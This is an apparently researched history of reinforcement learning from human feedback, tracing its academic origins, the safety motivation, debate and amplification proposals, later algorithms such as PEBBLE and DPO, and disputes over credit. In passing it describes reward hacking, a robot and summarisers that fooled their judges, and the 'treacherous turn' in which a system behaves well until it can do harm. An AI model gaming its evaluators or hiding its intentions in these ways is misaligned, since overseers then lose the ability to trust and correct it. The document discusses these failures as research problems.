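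In 2012, Knox and Stone trained new Mountain Car agents on fixed models of people's approval, a test very similar to the one Ibarz and colleagues later ran. Knox and Stone were trying to explain why earlier systems had discounted future reward so heavily. Ibarz and colleagues asked directly whether an agent would exploit a learned reward, and cited Amodei and colleagues on reward hacking as a general problem. The safety purpose therefore made exploitation of the reward model something to test for in its own right, using a kind of experiment that academic researchers had already run.

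### The programme of later work

Two of the academic groups had allowed for judges who make mistakes. In 2018 the safety researchers took up the harder case of a judge who cannot evaluate the behaviour at all. They published three proposals that year, each co-written by at least one of the 2017 paper's authors.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines the agent alignment problem as creating agents that behave as the user intends. It proposes learning a reward function from interaction with the user and training the agent on it, as in the 2017 work, and extending this method to complex and general tasks. In a recursive version, agents trained this way help people evaluate the next, more capable agent.

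*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier parts of it. For example, someone who couldn't judge a long engineering report alone might do so with AI assistants that each check one calculation. The assistants' combined work then trains a stronger system, which becomes the assistant in the next round.

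Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the third method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which made the better case. The researchers hoped that a false claim would have a weak point the opponent could expose, so the judge would have to check only that point. The paper supports this with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time can check a single system's short proof for problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues also warned that debate would need other safety methods, because the training process could be unsafe even if the finished system was aligned.

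The proof assumes debaters with enormous computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest debater in the 2018 version may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. The paper introduces new forms of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, a polynomial number could be 50², or 2,500, and an exponential number could be 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

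Researchers have kept working on debate since then. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, uses debate as the basis for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian government's AI Safety Institute. The safety purpose clearly changed what researchers did in this line of work, which began with the problem of judging systems more capable than people. The academic experiments on games, robots and translation had not needed to solve that problem.

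### Christiano's case for RLHF

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some people concerned about AI risk had come to think that RLHF did more harm than good, because it made AI more profitable without making it safe. Christiano's reply depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

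Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI help, to evaluate a system's actions by their expected consequences and train the system towards actions they rate highly. One alternative is to write down a formula for what humans value. RLHF's later success in chatbots shows that Christiano's strategy is useful, but not that it will work for systems more capable than their judges. Christiano accepts that if the whole approach could not work, that would be a powerful argument against having developed RLHF.

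The simple version will run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate, and because a system might behave well until it was in a position to do serious harm, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. The robot hand is good evidence that people can misjudge what they see, and so are the OpenAI summaries whose predicted reward kept rising after their quality had begun to fall. Neither is evidence of a treacherous turn, because neither system was waiting for a chance to do harm. Christiano calls it an open empirical question whether such deception would emerge despite simple countermeasures. He thinks existing arguments make it plausible but cannot justify a probability of 90 percent rather than 50.

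Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers they spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical for "more boring reasons", and so took little interest in its deeper problems. Nobody can directly check this memory of private conversations from several years earlier. *Efficient feedback*, written before the experiments, treats cost as a serious obstacle. Wirth and colleagues saw scale as a major obstacle, though one of the 2017 paper's reviewers did not. The academics who had trained agents on human judgements obviously thought it practical for small tasks. Christiano's claim is plausible for deep RL but probably too broad for research on human feedback as a whole.

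The more ambitious methods of debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all require a system to learn from expensive judgements, so Christiano argues that researchers had to get RLHF working before they could build them. A working version would also show whether the predicted failures were real, and that evidence would be more persuasive than speculation.

The first experiments on the more ambitious methods support this premise only in part. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on algorithmic problems, and the only experiment in the 2018 debate paper used images of handwritten digits. Neither needed people to compare clips or texts. The premise better fits the intended use, debate in ordinary language with human judges, which required a language model that could learn from people's decisions.

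Christiano also answers the objection that RLHF covers up problems by training systems to look good. Researchers can still train models without it, or have weak judges train a model and stronger judges check the result. RLHF also makes it easier to produce realistic failures in the laboratory, such as systems that mislead their judges. But this answer depends on developers looking for hidden problems, and a company with a well-behaved product has less reason to look. Christiano replies that companies without RLHF would have used cruder fixes, and adds that improving RLHF does not automatically count as progress on alignment.

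### Would others have built it anyway?

The last premise is that RLHF did little to speed up AI. Christiano wrote that it was "not that important to the bottom line" and that other people would have had growing commercial reasons to develop it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared, disagreed strongly in the comments.

Habryka argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that nobody else had been about to build it. By Habryka's count, a year and a half passed between the two systems, though the gap was closer to two and a half years. In that time, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF process except Anthropic, whose staff overlapped heavily with the OpenAI team. Habryka also accused defenders of RLHF of inconsistency, since they had earlier argued that the work mattered because others would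 probably not do it.

Christiano answered that RLHF would have happened eventually, and that the benefit was in doing it earlier and more cleanly. He said that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman worked mainly on RL and would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was not an independent case, since he was also motivated by safety. Schulman's record supports both views. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and was lead author of the paper on TRPO, the RL algorithm that the 2017 system used for its robots.

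Habryka said that RLHF teams in organisations unconnected to Christiano's work would be more convincing evidence. University research on language nearly meets this test, because the Heidelberg and Maryland groups began their work on translation without building on the 2017 paper and would probably have continued without it. However, they had not yet fitted a deep reward model to human comparisons, and when Kreutzer and colleagues did so, they used the 2017 paper's formula. No university group had the money to train a model like InstructGPT. The academic work makes it likely that someone would have developed RLHF for language, but gives little idea of when a large company would have adopted it.

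More recent work fits Christiano's claim that commercial interest would grow. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind algorithm that updates the reward model and the language model continually as new human choices arrive. The algorithm needs much less human data than earlier RLHF, which the paper presents as a gain in efficiency. In 2015, Christiano had wanted to reduce the amount of human feedback needed as a contribution to AI control. By 2026 this was also an ordinary engineering goal, though companies' interest in improving a proven method is little evidence of whether they would have invented it.

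### Did it speed up commercial AI?

The two also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that training on good example dialogues, without RL, would have had a very similar effect.

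As evidence, Christiano compared two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning and text-davinci-003 by RL on a reward model. The difference in quality seemed real but modest. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained the older model on outputs that people had rated highly. Both models therefore used human judgements, so the comparison tests the RL step and not the value of those judgements. The models may also have differed in other ways. OpenAI's labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only by imitation, but that does not show how many fewer people would have used the weaker version.

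In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became known for aggressive replies, and Habryka used it as a second comparison. Citing another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, Habryka concluded that RLHF made the difference in whether a chatbot was a viable product. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly. It repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although their developers had not used RLHF either. Since the claim about Sydney's training was a guess, the episode is weak evidence for either side. It does raise the possibility that RLHF matters more for preventing embarrassing answers than for improving average ones, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about the embarrassing ones.

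The argument about money was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, an estimate Christiano at first called unreasonable. Habryka was counting all AI spending in 2023, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft, and guessed the total at $200 billion to $500 billion. On that definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was willing to accept.

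They still disagreed about how much sooner ChatGPT's release would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level. Christiano guessed one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, expecting much of the new money to go directly into AGI research, and worried even more about a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share of his estimate at least 4 to 8 weeks.

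In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that their own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Neither of them offered a measurement, and no later event could show how many weeks sooner AGI will arrive because of one product.

The size of the head start affects both the benefits and the drawbacks of the early work. If other researchers would have built RLHF a year later, the safety teams gained a year to study its failures and work on better methods, and the companies gained a year of commercial progress. Christiano concedes that the safety teams used some of this time poorly. Most of the follow-up work failed with models of GPT-3's size and only began to work with later ones. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the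 necessary size by a factor of about 100. He thinks the most compelling argument against the value of the early work is that researchers could have waited for better models and spent the intervening years on methods that work at a smaller scale.

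## Academic research on preferences since 2017

While the safety teams moved on to debate and amplification, university researchers started from the 2017 system and tested its assumptions. The system needed thousands of human answers, treated a preference as a comparison of total reward, trained a separate reward model, and gave every behaviour a single score. Researchers have since found alternatives to all four, though most have been tested only on small problems or under assumptions of their own.

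### Fewer answers and harder tests

In September 2017, three months after the preprint by Christiano and colleagues, Peter Stone and researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory extended TAMER from hand-picked features to screen images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) points out that the system from OpenAI and DeepMind had to run about 10 million steps in a simulator while people answered its queries. A physical robot can't do that. The Deep TAMER agent needed a few thousand steps and ran on a laptop. One network, trained beforehand on random play, compresses two successive screen images into 100 numbers. A smaller network then learns to predict the trainer's approval of each action. It trains repeatedly on old feedback because a person responds only about once every 25 steps.

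Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, giving roughly 1,000 feedback signals. After seven minutes the agents' average score had passed the trainers' own, and six of the nine people trained an agent that bowled better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. Standard deep RL algorithms play Bowling poorly even after 50 million steps, probably because the game awards points so rarely. But Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling, which suits human feedback unusually well because only a few decisions matter and the pins fall within seconds of the throw.

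*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), from the University of California, Berkeley, still used comparisons but aimed to need fewer of them. An untrained robot moves at random, which gives a judge little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore before anyone compares its behavior, rewarding it for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The 2017 system relied on RL algorithms that discard experience after each update, partly because the rewards attached to it go out of date. PEBBLE keeps old experience and recalculates its rewards every time the reward model changes, as Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann had done on small tasks in 2016.

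With 1,400 answers from a simulated judge, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A rebuilt version of the 2017 system received up to 2,100 answers and still did worse than its own counterpart trained on the true reward. With the researchers as judges, a simulated hopper learned a backflip from 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, and a four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. An agent trained on a benchmark's handwritten reward earned top scores by walking on one leg, but walked on both after 200 human answers.

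Most of these numbers came from a simulated judge that never made a mistake. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with less reliable simulated judges. One reverses 10 percent of its answers. Another chooses according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often errs when two clips have similar total rewards. A third is short-sighted and gives a reward ten steps before the end of a clip 35 percent of the weight of a reward at the end. A fourth calls similar clips a tie, and a fifth skips pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour.

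On two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE and the 2017 method both learned fairly efficiently from correct answers but often did badly when 10 percent of answers were wrong, a rate at the high end of what Ibarz and colleagues had found in people. On the four-legged robot, the hardest task, allowing ties or skipped questions worked better than requiring a perfect judge to choose every time. Asking about uncertain pairs also helped on this task, although the PEBBLE experiments had shown no extra gain on easier robots. This difference may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about how to choose questions.

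B-Pref's judges differ in how carefully they answer, but they all judge a clip by adding up its reward. The benchmark therefore can't show what happens if people judge clips in some other way.

### What a preference means

W. Bradley Knox, who had developed TAMER with Stone, returned to human feedback with this question. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call its regret. The usual formula compares the total rewards R of the two clips:

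P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

Their alternative compares the regrets G, and prefers the lower one:

P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(G₁ − G₂))

The regret of a single step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a). V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent could expect from state s onwards, and Q\*(s,a) is the total it could expect if it took action a and then behaved perfectly. A perfect action has a regret of 0. If actions have predictable results, the values in the middle of a clip cancel out, and the clip's regret is V\* at the start, minus R, minus V\* at the end.

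Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car near a brick wall. Suppose a crash loses 5 points, a scrape loses 2, and nothing else affects the score. In clip A, the car speeds towards the wall when it could have stopped, and the clip ends just before a crash that has become unavoidable. Clip B begins with the car about to crash, but the driver swerves and only scrapes the wall.

| Clip | Best total from the start | Reward in the clip | Best total from the end | Regret |
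|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: speeds towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| B: swerves and scrapes it | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The summed-reward formula gives clip A an 88 percent chance of being preferred, while the regret formula gives clip B a 99 percent chance. Most people would surely prefer B. It also shows the kind of good recovery from a bad start that the 2017 system had no way to detect.

To test whether summed reward or regret better describes how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid of 100 squares. The participants learned what each event was worth in dollars, then compared pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. Guessing would give a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, while summed reward gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57.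 This means that summed reward typically assigned a probability of about 54 percent to the answer people chose, and regret about 57 percent. Regret described people better, but neither formula predicted individual answers well.

The difference mattered more for learning. When the researchers split the answers into small sets of about 18 to 90, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often. With larger sets, both formulas succeeded. The summed-reward formula succeeded only after the researchers collected a second round of answers specifically to improve it, because on the first round it produced worse driving than random choice. However, the regret formula requires the best achievable total reward under every reward function the algorithm considers, which is easy to approximate on a small grid but hard almost anywhere else. It also assumes that judges recognise good behaviour when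 they see it.

Chance is another reason to doubt summed reward as the basis for preferences. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a gamble either wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better by half a point on average, but it would be worse than the safe action if the prize were 9. With either prize, a judge who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so no number of these answers can show whether the agent should gamble. A judge who compares decisions prefers the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, whether or not the gamble happens to win.

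*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for how the 2017 method could work so well if people judge by regret. In that case, the function that the method fits estimates negative regret, not reward. The best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises the total still learns the right policy. It may even learn faster, because each step's score immediately shows whether the action was good.

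This would fit the contractors in Enduro, who rewarded progress before any car had been overtaken. It can't explain why simulated robots did slightly better with 1,400 computed answers than with the true reward, since the program giving those answers did compare summed rewards. Knox and colleagues also found that errors in the estimate can lift the best score above 0 in some states, and an agent that finds a loop of such states may repeat it forever. Knox and Stone had met the same problem in 2012, when trainers gave too much praise.

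### Changing the judges instead of the formula

Another way to close the gap is to get people to judge as the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They displayed the total reward or regret beside each route, trained people to calculate one of these numbers, or reworded the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by total reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements by regret.

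| Intervention | People per group | Moved answers towards summed reward? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, judging another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the number is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that the algorithm is supposed to learn. The failure in the third row probably came from fatigue, since people trained to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because even without training, people's answers fitted the regret formula better than trained people's answers fitted summed reward. With nine or ten people per group, the smaller effects are uncertain, but the study suggests that the wording of instructions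 is part of the method.

Both formulas are now in regular use. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes them as the two mainstream models. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the judge only has to understand how the current policy is likely to continue, not what perfect behaviour would be. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to training language models. The choice between the formulas has made little difference for most language models so far, because developers treat an answer as a single step. It should matter more for long conversations and for agents that take many actions.

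### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the RL step in the common recipe for language models has a known solution, which makes a separate reward model unnecessary. As Ziegler and colleagues had noted, the best policy π under the usual penalty multiplies the original model's probability ρ for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

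r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer to prompt x. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels out. What remains is a formula for people's choices that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two language models:

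P(y₁ preferred) = q₁^β / (q₁^β + q₂^β), where q = π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)

Training adjusts π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the model has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. If β is 1, the formula gives the preferred answer a 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80 percent, chance of being chosen. If β is 0.1, the chance is only 53 percent. To reach 80 percent, the ratio of new to old probability would have to be about a million times as large for the preferred answer as for the other. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from where it started, as a weak penalty does in RL.

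Rafailov and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation (DPO) was at least as good as RL for summaries, short dialogues and control of tone, and much simpler to run. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO still depends on the Bradley-Terry model. In its basic form, it also learns only from answers that people have already compared, whereas a separate reward model can score new ones.

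Rafailov and colleagues contrast their method with PbRL algorithms, which they say generally estimate a scoring function first. Most do, but Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already learned policies directly from comparisons in 2012. The new part of Rafailov and colleagues' method was a formula that works for large neural networks.

DPO treats each answer as one action. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to behaviour with many steps by starting from regret. The derivation assumes a form of RL that also rewards randomness in the policy. Under this assumption, the negative regret of an action equals α × log π\*(a|s), where π\* is the best policy and α sets the weight given to randomness. The algorithm can therefore use the policy's own probabilities in the regret formula, so it avoids the formula's main drawback, which was having to calculate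 regret.

When α is 1 and there is no discounting, a clip's strength is the product of the probabilities the policy assigns to the clip's actions. If these are 0.5 and 0.4 in the first clip and 0.1 and 0.5 in the second, the products are 0.2 and 0.05, and the first clip has an 80 percent chance of being preferred. Because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, the method also avoids the undetermined zero point that caused problems for reward models.

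Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons from judges who follow the regret formula. In simulated robot-arm tasks learned from camera images, it matched RL-based methods while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks. With limited data, though, a policy can fit every answer perfectly and still favour actions that appear in none of the clips. Earlier methods that used a reward model also had trouble with behaviour that no judge had seen. The researchers therefore add terms that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

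### When preferences form a cycle

Regret and DPO still give each behaviour a single score, and single scores can't represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three answers. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same strength, which predicts an even split for every pair.

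*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single score for each answer with a model that takes two answers and predicts which one people will prefer. Training then becomes a game between two policies, each trained to produce the preferred answer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. A policy that always gives A then loses to C two times in three. A policy that picks each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, and no policy can guarantee more.

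Researchers working on dueling bandits, a simpler problem in which an algorithm learns by comparing pairs of options, had already called such a policy a von Neumann winner. Kaufmann and colleagues credit another group with first applying the idea to RL from human feedback, also in 2023. Munos and colleagues add the usual penalty for moving away from the original model and train the policy against a mixture of its current and original versions. They prove that their algorithm converges in a simplified setting and test a practical version on summaries of Reddit posts. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the convergence proofs to a more realistic description of the policy and adds a step to stabilise training.

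It is less clear how much Nash learning helps when people simply disagree. If two-thirds of people prefer A to each alternative, the equilibrium without a penalty is to give A every time, and the remaining third never get what they prefer. Nash learning deals with majorities that contradict one another, but it does not determine whose preferences should count, which was the difficulty with the two tasters of roast pork.

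### What the proofs guarantee

Until 2019, there were few guarantees about how well PbRL algorithms would perform. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) gave what they believed was the first bound on regret, the reward an algorithm loses while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how the environment works and what the judge values. It draws two guesses from this distribution and runs the best policy for each, and the judge says which trajectory is better. Wilson's simpler method had chosen its comparisons in much the same way. The proof shows that the losses become negligible in the long run, but not how long that takes.

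In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020), Yichong Xu and colleagues presented algorithms that, with high probability, find a policy within any chosen distance of the best one after a bounded number of steps and comparisons. The guarantee requires that a judge's chance of preferring a trajectory depend on its hidden reward. If judges instead follow fixed preferences with no such link, there may be no single best policy.

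In 2021 Aldo Pacchiano, Aadirupa Saha and Jonathan Lee proved that an algorithm can limit the growth of its total loss to about the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the total loss is only about ten times as large, so the average loss per round falls by a factor of ten. These results apply to environments with a limited number of states, far fewer than an Atari game has. More recent theory also covers language models. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) studies how an algorithm should collect new comparisons while it updates both the reward model and the policy, but its guarantee too applies only if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

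### The open questions of 2017, and what to call the field

Later research has addressed some of the problems that Wirth and colleagues listed in their 2017 survey. Deep networks have solved the problem of scale for many tasks. Comparing clips with different starting states works in practice, and the regret formula makes the correction the survey suggested by accounting for the value of the starting state. PEBBLE and later methods have reduced the number of preference answers needed, though it is still not negligible. Researchers have also combined comparisons with demonstrations, from the Atari work of 2018 to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025).

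Researchers have made the least progress on the German group's concern about incomparable outcomes. B-Pref's algorithms discard a question when the judge finds two clips incomparable, and the delivery-game studies excluded every "can't tell" answer, as the 2017 system did.

Academic and safety research have become harder to separate. Both Berkeley papers and Knox's 2022 paper cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when explaining why rewards are difficult to write. The laboratories behind the 2025 study of judges list funders that include the US National Science Foundation and the Navy's research office, as well as Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both fund AI safety research.

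The use of the terms "preference-based RL" and "RLHF" has also become mixed. In 2021, Lee and colleagues used "preference-based RL" even for OpenAI's work on summaries. In 2023, Hejna and colleagues applied the term "RLHF" to robot control. The older name is still used, for instance in the 2024 review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* uses "RLHF" for the 2017 method under the heading "Preference-Based RL" and recommends Wirth's survey for earlier work. *SP3O* uses both names together, as "PbRL/RLHF".

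## How RLHF came to be described as a safety invention

Researchers now use the names PbRL and RLHF for much the same work, but official biographies and tutorials often cover only one side of its history. In an April 2024 press release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, the U.S. Department of Commerce introduced Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety and said he had "pioneered work on" RLHF, "a foundational technical AI safety technique". UT Austin's staff biography of W. Bradley Knox, *Brad Knox*, also lists "pioneering work on" RLHF, as well as on RL with a human in the loop. Knox's first TAMER paper came out nine years before the 2017 paper.

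### Five claims in one

Both biographies can be right, because the statement that RLHF came from AI safety can mean at least five things.

| Claim about | True if |
|---|---|
| The idea | Safety researchers were the first to train agents on people's judgements |
| The method that worked at scale | Safety researchers built the first system that learned hard tasks this way |
| The use on language models | Safety researchers were the first to train language models this way, or made it standard practice |
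| The name | Safety researchers coined "RLHF" or brought it into general use |
| The reputation | People widely describe RLHF as a safety technique, whoever invented it |

AI safety research did not originate the idea of learning from human feedback. Cobot was learning from its users' rewards in 2000, and by 2012 groups in Texas, France, Germany and Oregon had published methods that learn from approval or comparisons. Safety research has a much stronger claim to the method now called RLHF, because Christiano and colleagues combined a deep reward model with deep RL and real human judges, although most of the other parts already existed.

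University researchers used RL with simulated and then real human feedback to improve translation systems before OpenAI published any results on text. But the general-purpose assistants that made RLHF famous came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's alignment team built InstructGPT.

### The history of the name

The phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" is older than the abbreviation RLHF. Knox and Stone used "reward" instead of "feedback" in their 2012 title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. Nguyen and colleagues used the full phrase in their 2017 translation paper, and Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence put it in a title in 2020.

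Kaufmann and colleagues say that the term RLHF arose later as an alternative to PbRL, citing a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, the InstructGPT paper and the ChatGPT announcement. This is right about the abbreviation, but the full phrase was already in use, so alignment researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI popularised the name but did not coin it.

Many researchers cite the 2017 paper as the founding work of RLHF, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that Christiano and colleagues used the older name, preference-based RL, for their own work. In 2016 Christiano had also introduced the term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" for an agent that receives feedback on only part of its experience. That term did come from safety research, but it seldom appears in recent papers.

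RLHF overtook PbRL as the usual name between about 2021 and 2023. By the end of 2023, even Eyke Hüllermeier, one of the founders of PbRL, had co-written a survey with the newer name in its title.

PbRL and RLHF can also differ in scope. Kaufmann and colleagues list ten kinds of feedback, including numerical scores, corrections, advice about actions and comments in ordinary language, and count all of them as RLHF. They count only four as PbRL: comparisons of trajectories, rankings of trajectories, preferences between states and preferences between actions. By these definitions, TAMER's key presses are RLHF but not PbRL.

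The starting date of RLHF therefore depends on how it is defined. If it includes any human feedback that defines the agent's goal, it is at least as old as Cobot. If the feedback must be a comparison, RLHF began in 2011. If the method must also use a deep reward model, it began in 2017.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that some researchers distinguish PbRL from RLHF in another way, using PbRL only for methods that learn a policy directly from preferences. Most of the older algorithms in the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues learned a utility function, so the separate reward model in the 2017 system does not mark the start of a new field, though this usage would make it look that way.

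The change of name also makes the earlier work harder to find. A student who searches for "RLHF" will mostly find papers from 2021 onwards, because the earlier groups wrote about preferences, human reward or interactive shaping. To find their work, the student has to follow references from a newer paper or read a survey.

### How OpenAI described the method

In June 2017, OpenAI presented the new algorithm as a step towards safe AI. The announcement begins with the danger of giving a system a goal that is slightly wrong, and ends by calling the work representative of what OpenAI's safety team does and inviting readers to join. OpenAI acknowledged that the idea was not new. It wrote that machine learning systems with human feedback "have been explored before", with a separate link on each of those four words, and that "we've scaled up the approach". The 2017 paper makes a similar claim. The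 post does not name any of the earlier researchers, so readers had to follow the links to learn who they were.

OpenAI's InstructGPT announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), first calls RLHF "an existing technique" and later "a method we helped pioneer in our earlier alignment research". "Helped" allows for other contributors, but the post does not name them. For its earlier alignment research, OpenAI cites three papers by its own staff, one of them written with DeepMind. None of the post's 20 references is to work by the Texas, French or German groups.

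In the same post, OpenAI calls InstructGPT the first application of its alignment research to its product. This is probably correct as a claim about OpenAI's history, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about the history of RLHF.

When OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT ten months later, it wrote that it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT. It credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but did not explain where the method came from, which a product announcement does not need to do. ChatGPT introduced RLHF to far more people than any research paper had, and they learned of it as a way to make a chatbot less harmful.

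None of these statements about RLHF's origin is false, but the academic work became less visible at each step, from four links in 2017 to an unexplained "helped" in early 2022 and nothing by the end of that year. A reader tracing RLHF back from ChatGPT would reach InstructGPT and then the 2017 paper, and would find Akrour, Wilson or Knox only in that paper's account of related work.

### Biographies and tutorials

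Official descriptions of Christiano give him different degrees of credit for RLHF. The staff page of NIST (2024), the standards agency that housed the AI Safety Institute, repeated the Commerce Department's statement that he "pioneered work on" RLHF. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation's announcement says that he led alignment research at OpenAI and "contributed foundational work on" RLHF. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) credited him in nearly the same words with "contributing foundational work in the training method known as" RLHF.

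"Foundational" is easier to defend than "pioneered," which suggests that Christiano was among the first. His work is foundational if later work builds on it, and InstructGPT and ChatGPT did build on the 2017 paper. METR's *Paul Christiano* makes the narrowest claim, that his work at OpenAI included leading the research on that paper. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, so it had no obvious reason to play down his role.

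Of these organisations, only the two government bodies called RLHF a safety technique. They were introducing a head of AI safety, so it made sense to present his best-known work as a contribution to safety. Axios called it a training method, which is how most companies use it today. The emphasis on safety has therefore not simply increased with each retelling.

Tutorials and reading lists tend to shorten the history further. A tutorial on the programming site freeCodeCamp moves the starting point to 2022 and says the success of InstructGPT "pioneered many of the alignment techniques" in ChatGPT and GPT-4. The *RL from Human Feedback (RLHF) Reading List*, which Mouhssine Rifaki of Stanford last updated in April 2026, opens with six papers, the oldest from 2017. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic wrote five of them, and the other is the Stanford paper on direct preference optimisation.

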